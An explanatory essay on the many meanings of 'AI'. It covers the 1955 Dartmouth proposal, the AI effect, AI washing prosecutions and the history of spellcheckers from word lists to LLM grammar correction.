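# Why one word, "AI", covers spellcheck, machine translation and chatbots, and what that does to public debate

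## What the word "AI" is used for

"Artificial intelligence", or "AI", covers many different things, as "vehicle" covers bicycles and trucks. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term in a 1955 grant proposal to name a line of research. People now use it for software of several quite different designs, for the companies that sell that software, and for machines that nobody has built.

In one day, a person might use face unlock, a spam filter, a spellchecker, a translation app and a chatbot, and have their credit score checked by a bank. Most people would readily call the chatbot AI, and companies often use the word for face unlock and translation too. Hardly anyone uses it for spam filters or spellcheckers, yet Steinbrueck (2026), in *Talking about 'AI'*, includes both under the term, along with credit checks, Face ID and ChatGPT. She also thinks that in most conversations "AI" means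 chatbots and image generators.

Whether people call a technique "AI" depends partly on how familiar it is. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into editable text. People once widely considered it AI. The general public no longer does, although the software still relies on textbook AI methods. This tendency to stop calling a technique "AI" once it works and is familiar is known as the AI effect.

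### The kinds of system

The oldest kind is the rule-based system, which learns nothing from data. People write the rules, and the computer checks the input against them and gives the response that the matching rule specifies. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, worked this way. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some of its rules. One swapped "I" and "you" to turn a statement back into a question, and another responded to the word "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Rules can also support much more impressive systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which only yield legal moves, and it found good moves by calculating ahead through possible continuations.

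Machine learning sets a program's behaviour by finding patterns in example data. For a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and the program counts how often each word occurs in the two groups. If "lottery" appears in one spam message in twenty and one ordinary message in a thousand, its presence in a new message multiplies the odds of spam by fifty, without anyone having written a rule about lotteries. The program combines many such clues into one score.

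Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and it has dominated the field since about 2012. The input is converted to numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable strengths, called "weights", adds up the products, applies a simple cut-off and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. In an image network, the early layers come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to things like faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts. Face unlock uses such a network to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and the phone opens if that list is close enough to the one stored at setup.

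Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Systems that produce text are built around a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot is a very large neural network of this kind. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next piece of a word). The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it answers a question usefully instead of producing more questions. Many newer systems also write out long intermediate working before the reply, which helps a good deal with mathematics and code.

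Most current AI agents are LLMs run in a loop by ordinary code, known as scaffolding, which connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The model outputs a command, and the scaffolding carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task is finished. Steinbrueck gives the example of the request "Book me a trip to Berlin", which requires searching, comparing options and making a purchase.

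Most of these kinds of AI are nested. Today's agents contain LLMs, LLMs are one sort of generative AI, nearly all current generative AI is deep learning, and deep learning is a branch of machine learning. Rule-based systems fall outside this nesting but share some features with the other kinds. The OECD points out that some machine-learning methods produce if-then rules, and ELIZA, a rule-based program, produced text on request sixty years ago without any learning. Older machine learning is still in use. People often call it "traditional AI", but a more exact name is "specialised models", meaning learned models that each do one task, like the spam filter and the face network.

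A single product can mix several kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the 2025 model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combined several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests, and much of the rest is hand-written code. The distinction matters for complaints because storing people's conversations is a company's decision about the product, as Steinbrueck says, and no LLM requires it. Outsiders may struggle to tell what kind of software is running. The bank's credit check is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, and that term deliberately leaves open whether the software uses rules or learning.

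### A field, a set of techniques, a class of products, an industry

Knowing all the kinds of AI system is not always enough to tell what "AI" means in a sentence. In "she took a degree in AI", it means a research field, which has had its own conferences since 1969. In "the bank uses AI to catch card fraud", it means a set of techniques. In "the AI gave me a recipe", it means a product, and in "AI took in $252 billion of investment in 2024" (a figure Bender cites), it means an industry.

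"AI" can mean a field, a technique or a consumer product, and a shift between these meanings is easy to miss because each use is ordinary. The claim "AI is seventy years old" is true of the field, true of some techniques but not others, and false of chatbots as a consumer product, which Steinbrueck dates to the arrival of generative AI in 2022. Someone could argue that AI has been around for seventy years, that chatbots are AI, and that society has therefore had seventy years to get used to chatbots. The argument fails because "AI" changes meaning between its steps, an error logicians call equivocation. The error is obvious here but much harder to see when the subject is jobs or safety.

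In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a paper about protest against the technology, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) mainly object that speakers use "AI" for fundamentally different kinds of things, from methods to applications to infrastructure to speculative future machines, and often switch between them without signalling it. They argue that multiple meanings alone would be tolerable. They also separate three problems that are usually run together: "AI" does not consistently refer to a single class of objects, there are no agreed criteria for what qualifies, and the things under the label may share no common nature that would make them one kind of technology.

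*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) imagines a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. When there is a breakthrough in rocketry, the news reports that "vehicles" have become faster, and people ring their car dealer to ask when the faster models arrive. According to the book, ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants are about as different from each other as cars and rockets in how they work, who uses them and how they fail. The real situation is better in that English also has narrower words, such as "chatbot" and "spam filter", which people use all the time. But it is worse in that people agree less on what counts as AI than on what counts as a vehicle. Bicycles and rockets have little machinery in common, but everyone agrees that both are vehicles because they carry people or goods from one place to another.

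### What the word applies to and what it suggests

A word can suggest qualities that the things it names don't have. A "smart card" is a piece of plastic with a chip in it, but the name suggests cleverness. Similarly, "AI" suggests a machine that thinks, but the term covers a great deal of dull software, including spam filters.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that most of the force of the word "AI" comes from what it suggests. They treat it as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling a system AI lends it prestige and hints at intelligence or independence, however vague the description may be. Bender adds that using one name for protein folding, chess, translation and fluent conversation makes it sound as if one very flexible machine does them all. In fact, she writes, these are separate systems, each built for its purpose.

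The face network and the chess computer each do one job, but this is much less true of the systems most people now have in mind. A general-purpose chatbot can translate a menu, fix a typo and write some code, and developers did not build a separate machine for each job. The word "AI" suggests flexibility, which is roughly right for the chatbot and wrong for the credit score. Because both are called AI, the credit score can benefit from the chatbot's reputation. Bender makes the same point about salespeople, who can use the impression a fluent chatbot makes to sell products that contain nothing of the sort.

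Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the word changes what people think in two experiments, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In one, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", and rated what it stood for. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. They also rated it as more competent than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "automated system", but about as competent as "computer". The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 14% in human-likeness. However, participants rated the terms on their own, so they may have pictured different machines.

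The second experiment is the better test, because the situation stayed fixed and only the name changed. In it, 622 people read about a worker called Chris who was either assigned a maintenance job or had his customer calls evaluated. The decision was made by "the algorithm", "the artificial intelligence" or a system with another such name, or by a human manager. Overall, people trusted the system less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". So the word may suggest ability without increasing trust. The ranking varied by task, with "sophisticated statistical model" doing best of the software names for evaluating Chris and worst for assigning him work. All of this predates ChatGPT.

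A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. People in the United States read passages about LLMs or recommendation systems with either human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", or plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The study had 815 participants, including a separate group who read warnings about catastrophic risk. The wording made little or no difference to views on responsibility, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's overall effect on society. The warnings did shift opinions, so the method could detect a change. This is decent evidence that a few human-like verbs don't immediately mislead readers. It is weaker evidence about the label "AI", because the plain LLM passage still included the phrase "today's AI boom", so if the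 label makes people imagine a thinking machine, it would have done so in both groups.

### Why textbooks offer several definitions

Specialists have not settled on one definition of AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook many university courses use, sort their field's definitions into four approaches. These differ in whether the goal concerns thought or behaviour, and in whether the standard is a human being or rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing.

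Some researchers want a program to think like a human, going through the same steps as a person. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the reasoning steps of their General Problem Solver with those of people working on the same problems. In Alan Turing's test, a computer has to act like a human, and it passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Thinking rationally means drawing correct conclusions by logic. Acting rationally means choosing the action with the best expected outcome, and this approach has prevailed for most of the field's history.

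The definitions differ because the researchers wanted different things, and each one covers different software. A spam filter does not think like a person and could not pass for one, but it can act rationally. If losing a genuine message is 99 times as bad as letting one piece of spam through, the best policy is to file a message as spam only when the probability of spam is above 99%. A filter that follows this policy meets the textbook's preferred standard, even though it is a very simple program.

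Other definitions can include too much or too little. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, reviews several, including McCarthy's "science and engineering of making intelligent machines" and the philosopher John Haugeland's "exciting new effort to make computers think". He notes that if "intelligent" is defined too broadly, even a flywheel qualifies, since it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy. Too narrow a definition excludes the classic programs of the 1960s to 1980s, which are central examples of what people call AI. He settles for "artificial and intelligent", leaving both words vague, and thinks that in practice people classify a system by its resemblance to well-known examples such as ELIZA, Deep Blue and ChatGPT.

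Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Bender quotes, offer three working tests: whether the task would take a person creative effort or training, whether the behaviour emerged indirectly (from examples, say) or a developer specified it in code, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. These tests suit current products fairly well. But ELIZA and a calendar tool that runs on fixed rules both fail the second test, and only ELIZA appears in histories of AI. The OECD's member countries began work on the question in 2018 and found a continuum, with no clear line between what is AI and what isn't. They defined "AI system", which they considered more tangible and more useful for making policy, and left "AI" itself undefined.

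## The 1955 proposal that named the field

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a funding application. In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested support for ten people to work together for two months the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, who taught mathematics there, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Shannon, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information.

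Their plan rested on the conjecture that learning and everything else that makes up intelligence could "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They neither defined intelligence nor argued for the conjecture. If it is right, the hard part of building an intelligent machine is working out the description. The four men also thought that a shortage of good programs was holding the work back more than the speed or memory of computers.

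"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" lists seven topics. The first is how to write programs that make full use of existing computers. The second is language, on the guess that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. The third, "neuron nets", is how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts. The fourth is how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs, so that a program can do better than trying every possible answer in turn. The other three are self-improvement, forming abstractions from sensory data, and creativity, which the proposal suggests may be competent thinking plus some well-guided randomness.

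The name was broad from the start, because the proposal's topics shared a goal but had little in common as techniques. Rules for manipulating words lead towards rule-based systems, and neuron nets lead towards deep learning. The study of how much calculation a problem needs is now a branch of theoretical computer science that hardly anyone calls AI. *Conjoined Twins*, a historian's article in Communications of the ACM, points out that several of the topics already belonged to automata theory or cybernetics.

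### Why McCarthy chose it

McCarthy explained the choice several times, and the explanations don't quite match. In a 1973 BBC television debate, he said he had invented the term while trying to get money for the summer study, after an earlier book project had disappointed him. He and Shannon had begun collecting papers for the book in 1952. Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" was too flashy, so they called it *Automata Studies*, and most of the papers they received were about automata, simplified mathematical models of machines. McCarthy resolved to name his real goal next time.

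McCarthy was more offhand in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). He told the story of the disappointing book again, but said he had no phrase for the subject then. When the workshop came along, "I had to call it something". He vaguely felt he had heard "artificial intelligence" before, but could never trace it. The editors of the Oxford English Dictionary have no earlier example either, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*.

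McCarthy gave another reason in a late-1980s review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener had founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Cybernetic devices typically correct themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. McCarthy thought concentrating on analog feedback was a mistake, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a "guru" or to argue with him. He added that the four had been interested in human behaviour only for clues about how to get tasks done, and that "artificial" was meant to suggest this.

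Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came to Dartmouth for a few days and were further ahead than anyone else there, did study human behaviour. They called their work "complex information processing", a phrase they used in the subtitle of their 1956 paper on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. The phrase doesn't imply intelligence, which is a point in its favour, but it would fit a payroll program equally well. Simon did not think a computer processing a payroll was thinking, so the term didn't make the distinction he cared about. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he concluded that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay and would be easier to clean up than to get rid of.

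Bender holds that AI was a marketing term even in the 1955 proposal. She says the four men needed a single name for a diverse set of problems, wanted to appeal to their funder and wanted distance from Wiener. McCarthy confirmed the last motive, and the proposal's list of topics supports the first. Her claim about the funder is harder to judge. The historian in Communications of the ACM agrees with her that AI began as a brand, which researchers at a few elite institutions used to win support and strengthen their position in computer science. In 1973, McCarthy did connect the name with the search for money. But if Shannon was right that the phrase was too flashy, it was a risky choice for a funder as cautious as the Rockefeller Foundation. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy had approached the foundation early in 1955, and in June Robert Morison, its director of biological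 and medical research, was unsure whether there would be money for something so visionary.

The foundation eventually gave $7,500. McCarthy suggested in his review that historians should ask whether anyone there had written a memorandum justifying the grant, which would be better evidence than his own memory decades later. Without such a memorandum, "marketing term" seems about half right, because the name advertised the project but also described what the four men hoped to build. The claim that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer looks more like salesmanship, and McCarthy later called that idea "very much over optimistic".

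### The AI effect

One aim of the proposal was to have machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Once a program solves such a problem, the problem is no longer reserved for humans, so if the field is defined this way, each success removes a problem from it.

Earlier enthusiasts had defined machine thinking much more broadly. In *Giant Brains* (1949), the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley called any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from part to part and had flexible control over its operations. He gave instructions for building one from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. The AI researchers of the 1950s reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program, so fewer tasks counted as thinking as programming improved.

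The classic descriptions of the AI effect come from the 1970s. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979) that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet, though he is usually quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The misquotation turns a remark about how people protect their idea of what is special about humans into one about a label.

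Chess shows how the change happens. A simple chess program examines each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always replies as well as possible. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 positions, or about 1.5 million. McCarthy was one of several people who proposed a shortcut, now called alpha-beta. As he explained in his Computer History Museum interview, if a move lets the opponent capture your queen, you needn't work out what else the opponent could do, because you already know not to play it. With this shortcut, a program that happens to examine the best moves first needs to examine only about 2,450 positions, and it still finds the same move.

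Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this method on very fast special hardware. Every step is simple, and someone who has followed the steps may well decide that the machine is only calculating. Phones now run programs that beat grandmasters, and most people have concluded that chess doesn't take intelligence after all, rather than that phones are cleverer than people.

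Researchers often describe the AI effect as critics unfairly moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is. But in the case of chess, people had also learned something. Early researchers hoped that techniques for playing a board game would carry over to many other kinds of intellectual work, and they did not. Anyone who treated good chess as a sign of general ability in 1956 had a decent reason to stop by 1997. Specialists never stopped counting Deep Blue as AI. The public changed its mind about what chess requires, which is a bit different from reclassifying the program.

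Whether a technique counts as AI can also depend on who developed it. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute, which was building a robot called Shakey, published a route-finding method called A*. For each place it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it extends whichever route has the lowest total. Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection to AI, had already published a closely related method that uses only the distance travelled. A* came to be classed as AI, but Dijkstra's method did not. Something similar happened to operations research, the mathematics of running organisations efficiently. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Simon's recollection that people applied its tools to management problems alongside those of AI in the decade after 1955. After about 1960 the two disciplines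 separated, new generations trained in one knew little of the other, and only one kept the AI label, even where both were doing much the same kind of work.

### Dropping the name and taking it up again

An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse after inflated promises. Funders in the United States cut back after the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, and the mathematician James Lighthill's critical survey of 1973 had a similar effect in Britain. According to a historical note published with an online copy of the *Lighthill Report*, British academics and their funding body suffered a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in 1982. Its organisers called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", and under that name it became part of the Alvey Programme, a large government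 computing effort.

The historian in Communications of the ACM describes "expert systems" and "knowledge based systems" as alternatives to a tainted brand. These terms were also more exact than "AI". A knowledge-based system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form, often as several hundred if-then rules. So it's hard to tell how far researchers chose these terms to avoid the "AI" label and how far they chose them for precision.

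The old name soon recovered. Johnson (1984), in *Machinery of the Mind*, describes McCarthy in the exhibition hall of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were showing commercial products. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the phrase "AI winter" first appeared at the same 1984 meeting, as the topic of a public debate. Minsky and Roger Schank, who had lived through the slump of the 1970s, warned business people that enthusiasm had got out of hand and that disappointment would follow, as it did within a few years. Bender notes that researchers went on working on speech, vision and translation, often without mentioning AI. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

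The revival of AI after 2012 began with neural networks. That year a team from the University of Toronto entered one in a contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Other groups soon had similar success with speech and translation, and people began using the word "AI" again as these results came in.

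The term "AI" later came back with a different meaning. "Neuron nets" were on the 1955 list, but in the 1960s the field's leaders limited it to programs that manipulate symbols, and work on neural networks lost ground for two decades. Now "AI" refers almost exclusively to neural networks. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan called this an "interesting reversal" in a 2018 essay that *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes. Wiener's programme was close to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, while McCarthy's was closer to logic. Wiener's programme now dominates under the name McCarthy chose partly to get away from him.

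Companies had a simpler, financial reason to adopt the term. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40% of them. It also found that start-ups with the label raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology companies. Outside analysts had classified some of the start-ups, so not all of the 40% were pretending, but a founder who noticed the mistake had little reason to correct it.

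### AI washing

Some companies went further and lied about whether their products used AI, or how much they used. This is called AI washing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of the US cases, explains that the term comes from "greenwashing", which means making false or exaggerated claims about environmental benefits.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US investment markets, settled its first two cases over misleading claims about AI in March 2024. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had falsely claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its clients' data made its AI better at predicting "which companies and trends are about to make it big". It also found that Global Predictions, a firm in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely said its platform offered expert AI-driven forecasts.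 Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a case that also led to criminal charges, the head of the advertising company Kubient had promoted software that supposedly used AI to spot fake views of adverts, but its impressive results were not based on real data. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

The most elaborate case concerns Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) alleges that the founder, Albert Saniger, told investors the app bought things "without human intervention", except in a few unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors say the rate of automation was effectively zero. They say hundreds of contractors in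 a Philippine call centre were typing in the orders, and Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed this. He had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Quinn Emanuel, his is the first such case to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, finalised orders against the broadcaster Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms that had offered advertisers an "Active Listening" service. The FTC alleged that the companies had falsely claimed to use AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and target local adverts. The service actually resold email lists from data brokers (Quartz, 2026). Cox is paying $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The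 money should help the advertisers recover part of what they spent (The Desk, 2026). The case is odd because the companies were advertising a kind of surveillance that would have alarmed most of the public.

Workado is a borderline example. It sold a detector of AI-written text that it advertised as 98% accurate. The product did use AI, but the FTC alleged that its model had learned to classify only academic writing. The National Law Review reports that independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, which the agency compared to a coin toss. According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence.

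Regulators did not have to decide what AI is in any of these cases. They compared a specific statement with the facts, as they had with Theranos's blood tests, and Quinn Emanuel stresses that they applied familiar fraud law. Private investors also filed 15 class actions over companies' statements about AI in 2024 and 16 in 2025, up from seven in 2023. A vaguer claim is much safer for the seller. Saniger told investors specifically that Nate did not rely on "dumb bots", and prosecutors say he then had his engineers build bots. If he had promised only an "AI-powered" checkout, he could have argued that bots count as AI, because fixed rules have been part of AI since the 1950s.

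People therefore stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar, while companies apply the word more broadly when investors are keen on it. The public no longer calls optical character recognition AI, for example, but a company selling it today could truthfully market it as AI.

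## Spellcheck: from word lists to rewriting by chatbot

Programmers have built spelling correctors with nearly every kind of software described so far, from hand-written rules to LLMs, and people have called most of them "spellcheck". Following spellcheck makes it easier to see how these kinds of software differ, because the job stays roughly the same.

### A word list in an AI laboratory

Around 1960 Les Earnest, an engineer at MIT, was writing a program to read joined-up handwriting. The letters ran into each other, so he had to give the program a list of English words to check its readings against. Earnest, whose personal website dates this to 1961, calls it the first spelling checker. That claim is hard to settle, because Mitton's 2016 handbook chapter *Spellcheckers* puts the start of spellchecking in the late 1950s, while Earnest thinks the published histories are all wrong.

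In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lester D. “Les” Earnest* (2013), Earnest describes taking the word list to Stanford, where he helped start the artificial intelligence laboratory and ran it day to day for John McCarthy. He wanted a checker for ordinary text because of his own "rotten spelling". A student wrote a program that printed every word in a file that was missing from the list, with its page and line. It didn't suggest corrections and was only mildly popular. Another student, Ralph Gorin, then wrote an interactive version called SPELL, and in 1971 the laboratory put it on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, for anyone to copy.

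So spellcheck came partly out of an AI laboratory run by the man who named the field. But the method, described in Gorin's manual *SPELL* (1974), was simple. The program kept its dictionary as 6,760 short lists, grouped by a word's first two letters and its length. To check a word, it searched the one list that could contain it. If the word wasn't there, SPELL treated it as the result of one of four slips: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. It undid each slip in every possible position and kept any results that were in the dictionary.

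For the typo "acress", replacing one letter gives "access" or "across", adding one gives "actress", removing one gives "acres" or "cress", and swapping the first two gives "caress". When SPELL found only one candidate, it offered that as a guess, and when it found several, the user stepped through them and picked one.

This is a rule-based system. Its "training mode" treated a file as a "training set" and added every unfamiliar word to the dictionary, but it only stored the words and found no pattern in them. Gorin suggested that information about meaning might one day help choose the correction, but added that this would need a major restructuring because the dictionary would no longer fit in memory.

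Limited memory shaped other checkers too. McIlroy (1995), in *Development of a Spelling List*, first published in 1982, describes fitting 30,000 English words for the Unix program *spell* into 26,000 16-bit units, or about 52 kilobytes. Much of the saving came from storing stems and stripping prefixes and suffixes by rule. *Spell* flagged words but did not suggest corrections. McIlroy thought suggesting corrections was a bad idea unless a program could separate the plausible ones from the rest.

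### Putting the suggestions in order

According to Mitton, the word processor WordPerfect 5.1 offered 69 suggestions for "cort" in "I've cort a cold". They included "karate", "keyword" and "scirrhoid", but not "caught".

A spellchecker can rank its suggestions by edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one word into another. Mitton's example is the misspelling "yot". "Pot" is one change away. "Yoke" is two away, because you change the k to a t and drop the e. "Yacht" is three away, because you change the a to an o and drop the c and the h. Ranking by distance puts "pot" first and "yacht" last, although "yacht" is a very likely word for the writer to have meant.

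Giving each change its own penalty fixes this. Suppose typing y for p has a penalty of 5, since hardly anyone does it, while writing o for the a in "yacht" has a penalty of 1 and leaving out the silent "ch" a penalty of 2. Then "yacht" scores 3, "pot" scores 5 and, with similar penalties, "yoke" scores 7. The weakness is that somebody has to make up the numbers.

### The noisy channel

In 1990 Kernighan, Church and Gale, in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, took the numbers from data instead. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and their program, *correct*, handled words that *spell* had rejected. They imagined that a typist has a word *w* in mind and that some noise on the way to the keyboard turns it into the typo *t*. The program has only *t* and must work back to *w*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect to its cause, gives the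 probability of each candidate:

P(*w* given *t*) = P(*t* given *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*t*)

P(*t*) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The program picks the word that maximises P(*t* given *w*) × P(*w*). The first factor is how likely someone is to produce this typo when trying to type *w*, and the second is how common *w* is. Translation software of the same period used the same formula.

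For "acress", Kernighan and colleagues counted how often words appeared in 44 million words of Associated Press news. They added a half to each count so that a word missing from the news, such as "cress", would still score above zero. The score below is the adjusted count multiplied by the chance of the slip.

| Intended word | Count in the news text | Chance of this slip | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
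| acres | 2,879 | 417 in 13 million (extra s after e), plus 205 in 6 million (extra s after s) | 0.190 | 45% |
| actress | 1,343 | 55 in 470,000 (t dropped after c) | 0.157 | 37% |
| across | 8,436 | 93 in 10 million (e typed for o) | 0.077 | 18% |
| access | 2,280 | about 1 in 4.7 million (r typed for c) | 0.0005 | 0% |

If someone types "acress", they are about twice as likely to have meant "actress" as "across". "Across" is six times as common, but dropping a t after a c is nearly thirteen times as likely as typing e for o. "Caress" and "cress" are too rare to matter.

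The researchers also estimated the chances of each slip from the news text, which contained about two thousand typos a month. They didn't need a list of typos with their corrections, and nobody had to choose a penalty for each slip. They started by treating all slips as equally likely and ran the program over the words that *spell* had rejected. Then they counted the slips implied by its guesses, ran it again with those counts, and repeated the cycle.

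They tested the program on 329 typos that had two candidate corrections each and on which at least two of three human judges agreed. It matched the judges 87% of the time. It scored 80% when it used only the likelihood of each slip, and 75% when it used only the word counts. Each judge scored between 96% and 99% when compared with the other two.

The judges had the advantage of seeing the surrounding text. The typo came from the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour", so the intended word was "actress" and the program's first choice, "acres", was wrong. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, repeat the calculation with word counts from 404 million words of more general English. The same formula then gives a different wrong answer, "across", which scores 2.8 on their scale against 2.7 for "actress"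 and 2.0 for "acres".

They then took the neighbouring words into account. In their data "versatile" is equally likely to come before "actress" and "across", so it doesn't help. But "whose" is about 170 times as likely to follow "actress" (about 1 in 1,000) as "across" (6 in a million). When the chances of the slips are multiplied in as well, "actress" leads "across" by roughly 2,000 to 1.

A table of how likely each word is, alone or after the word before it, is a tiny language model. The main difference in input is that an LLM can take in many pages of preceding text instead of a single word.

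### Mistakes that are real words

A checker that only examines words missing from its dictionary will never flag "We had thirty minuets for lunch". Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are, like "minuets", real English words.

To find typos that happen to be real words, a spellchecker has to treat every word as a possible error. A method from 1991 computed the probability of the whole sentence and of every sentence that differed from it by one typo. In Mitton's example, "The thief licked the lock", the program would also try "liked", "kicked" and "picked", and would suggest a replacement if the new sentence was significantly more probable.

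A spellchecker that treats every word as a possible error can also change correct ones, a fault engineers call overcorrection. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. Assuming that people mistype one word in twenty, Jurafsky and Martin's model makes "the" about 35 times as likely as "thew" to be the intended word in the phrase "two of thew". That's probably right, but the same calculation turns unusual surnames into common nouns. Google's spelling system therefore left numbers and single letters alone, and changed a word only when the alternative was more probable by a set margin.

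### Neural correction, and a model that writes the paragraph again

Neural networks extended spellcheckers to grammar. Some researchers train a network to attach an instruction to every word, such as "keep", "delete" or "put in the past tense". Given "She go home yesterday", a good tagger marks "go" for the past tense and everything else as "keep". Others train a network to translate faulty English into correct English, writing out the whole sentence. Both kinds learn from sentences that people have corrected by hand. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026), both miss errors, because the tagger has a fixed stock of possible edits and the translator tends to copy its input. The same limitations mean that they make few changes.

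When someone pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks it to fix the grammar, the LLM behind it generates a new paragraph word by word, with the old one as part of its input. Most of the text comes through intact because the most probable next word is usually the one the writer used. But the LLM may replace a phrase that had nothing wrong with it if a smoother one is more probable.

Karpo and Chernodub compared corrections by models from early 2026 with those of people who had corrected the same sentences with as few changes as possible. When GPT-5.4 was simply asked to fix the errors, about 58% of its changes matched the human ones, and several other models did worse. Some of the remaining changes were presumably harmless alternatives, but the human correctors had seen no need for them. When the instructions demanded minimal edits and banned paraphrasing, GPT-5.4's match rate rose to 70%,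 but the share of real errors it fixed fell from 51% to 31%.

Better instructions helped a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when given a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, five examples, and many sentences at once. It scored 78.3 on a measure that counts unnecessary changes more heavily than missed errors, close to the 78.7 of the best single model trained specially for the task. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to produce several corrections of the same text and keep only the edits that enough of them share. Careful engineering can therefore mostly control these models' strong tendency to overcorrect, but a person who types "fix this" into a chatbot has done none of that engineering.

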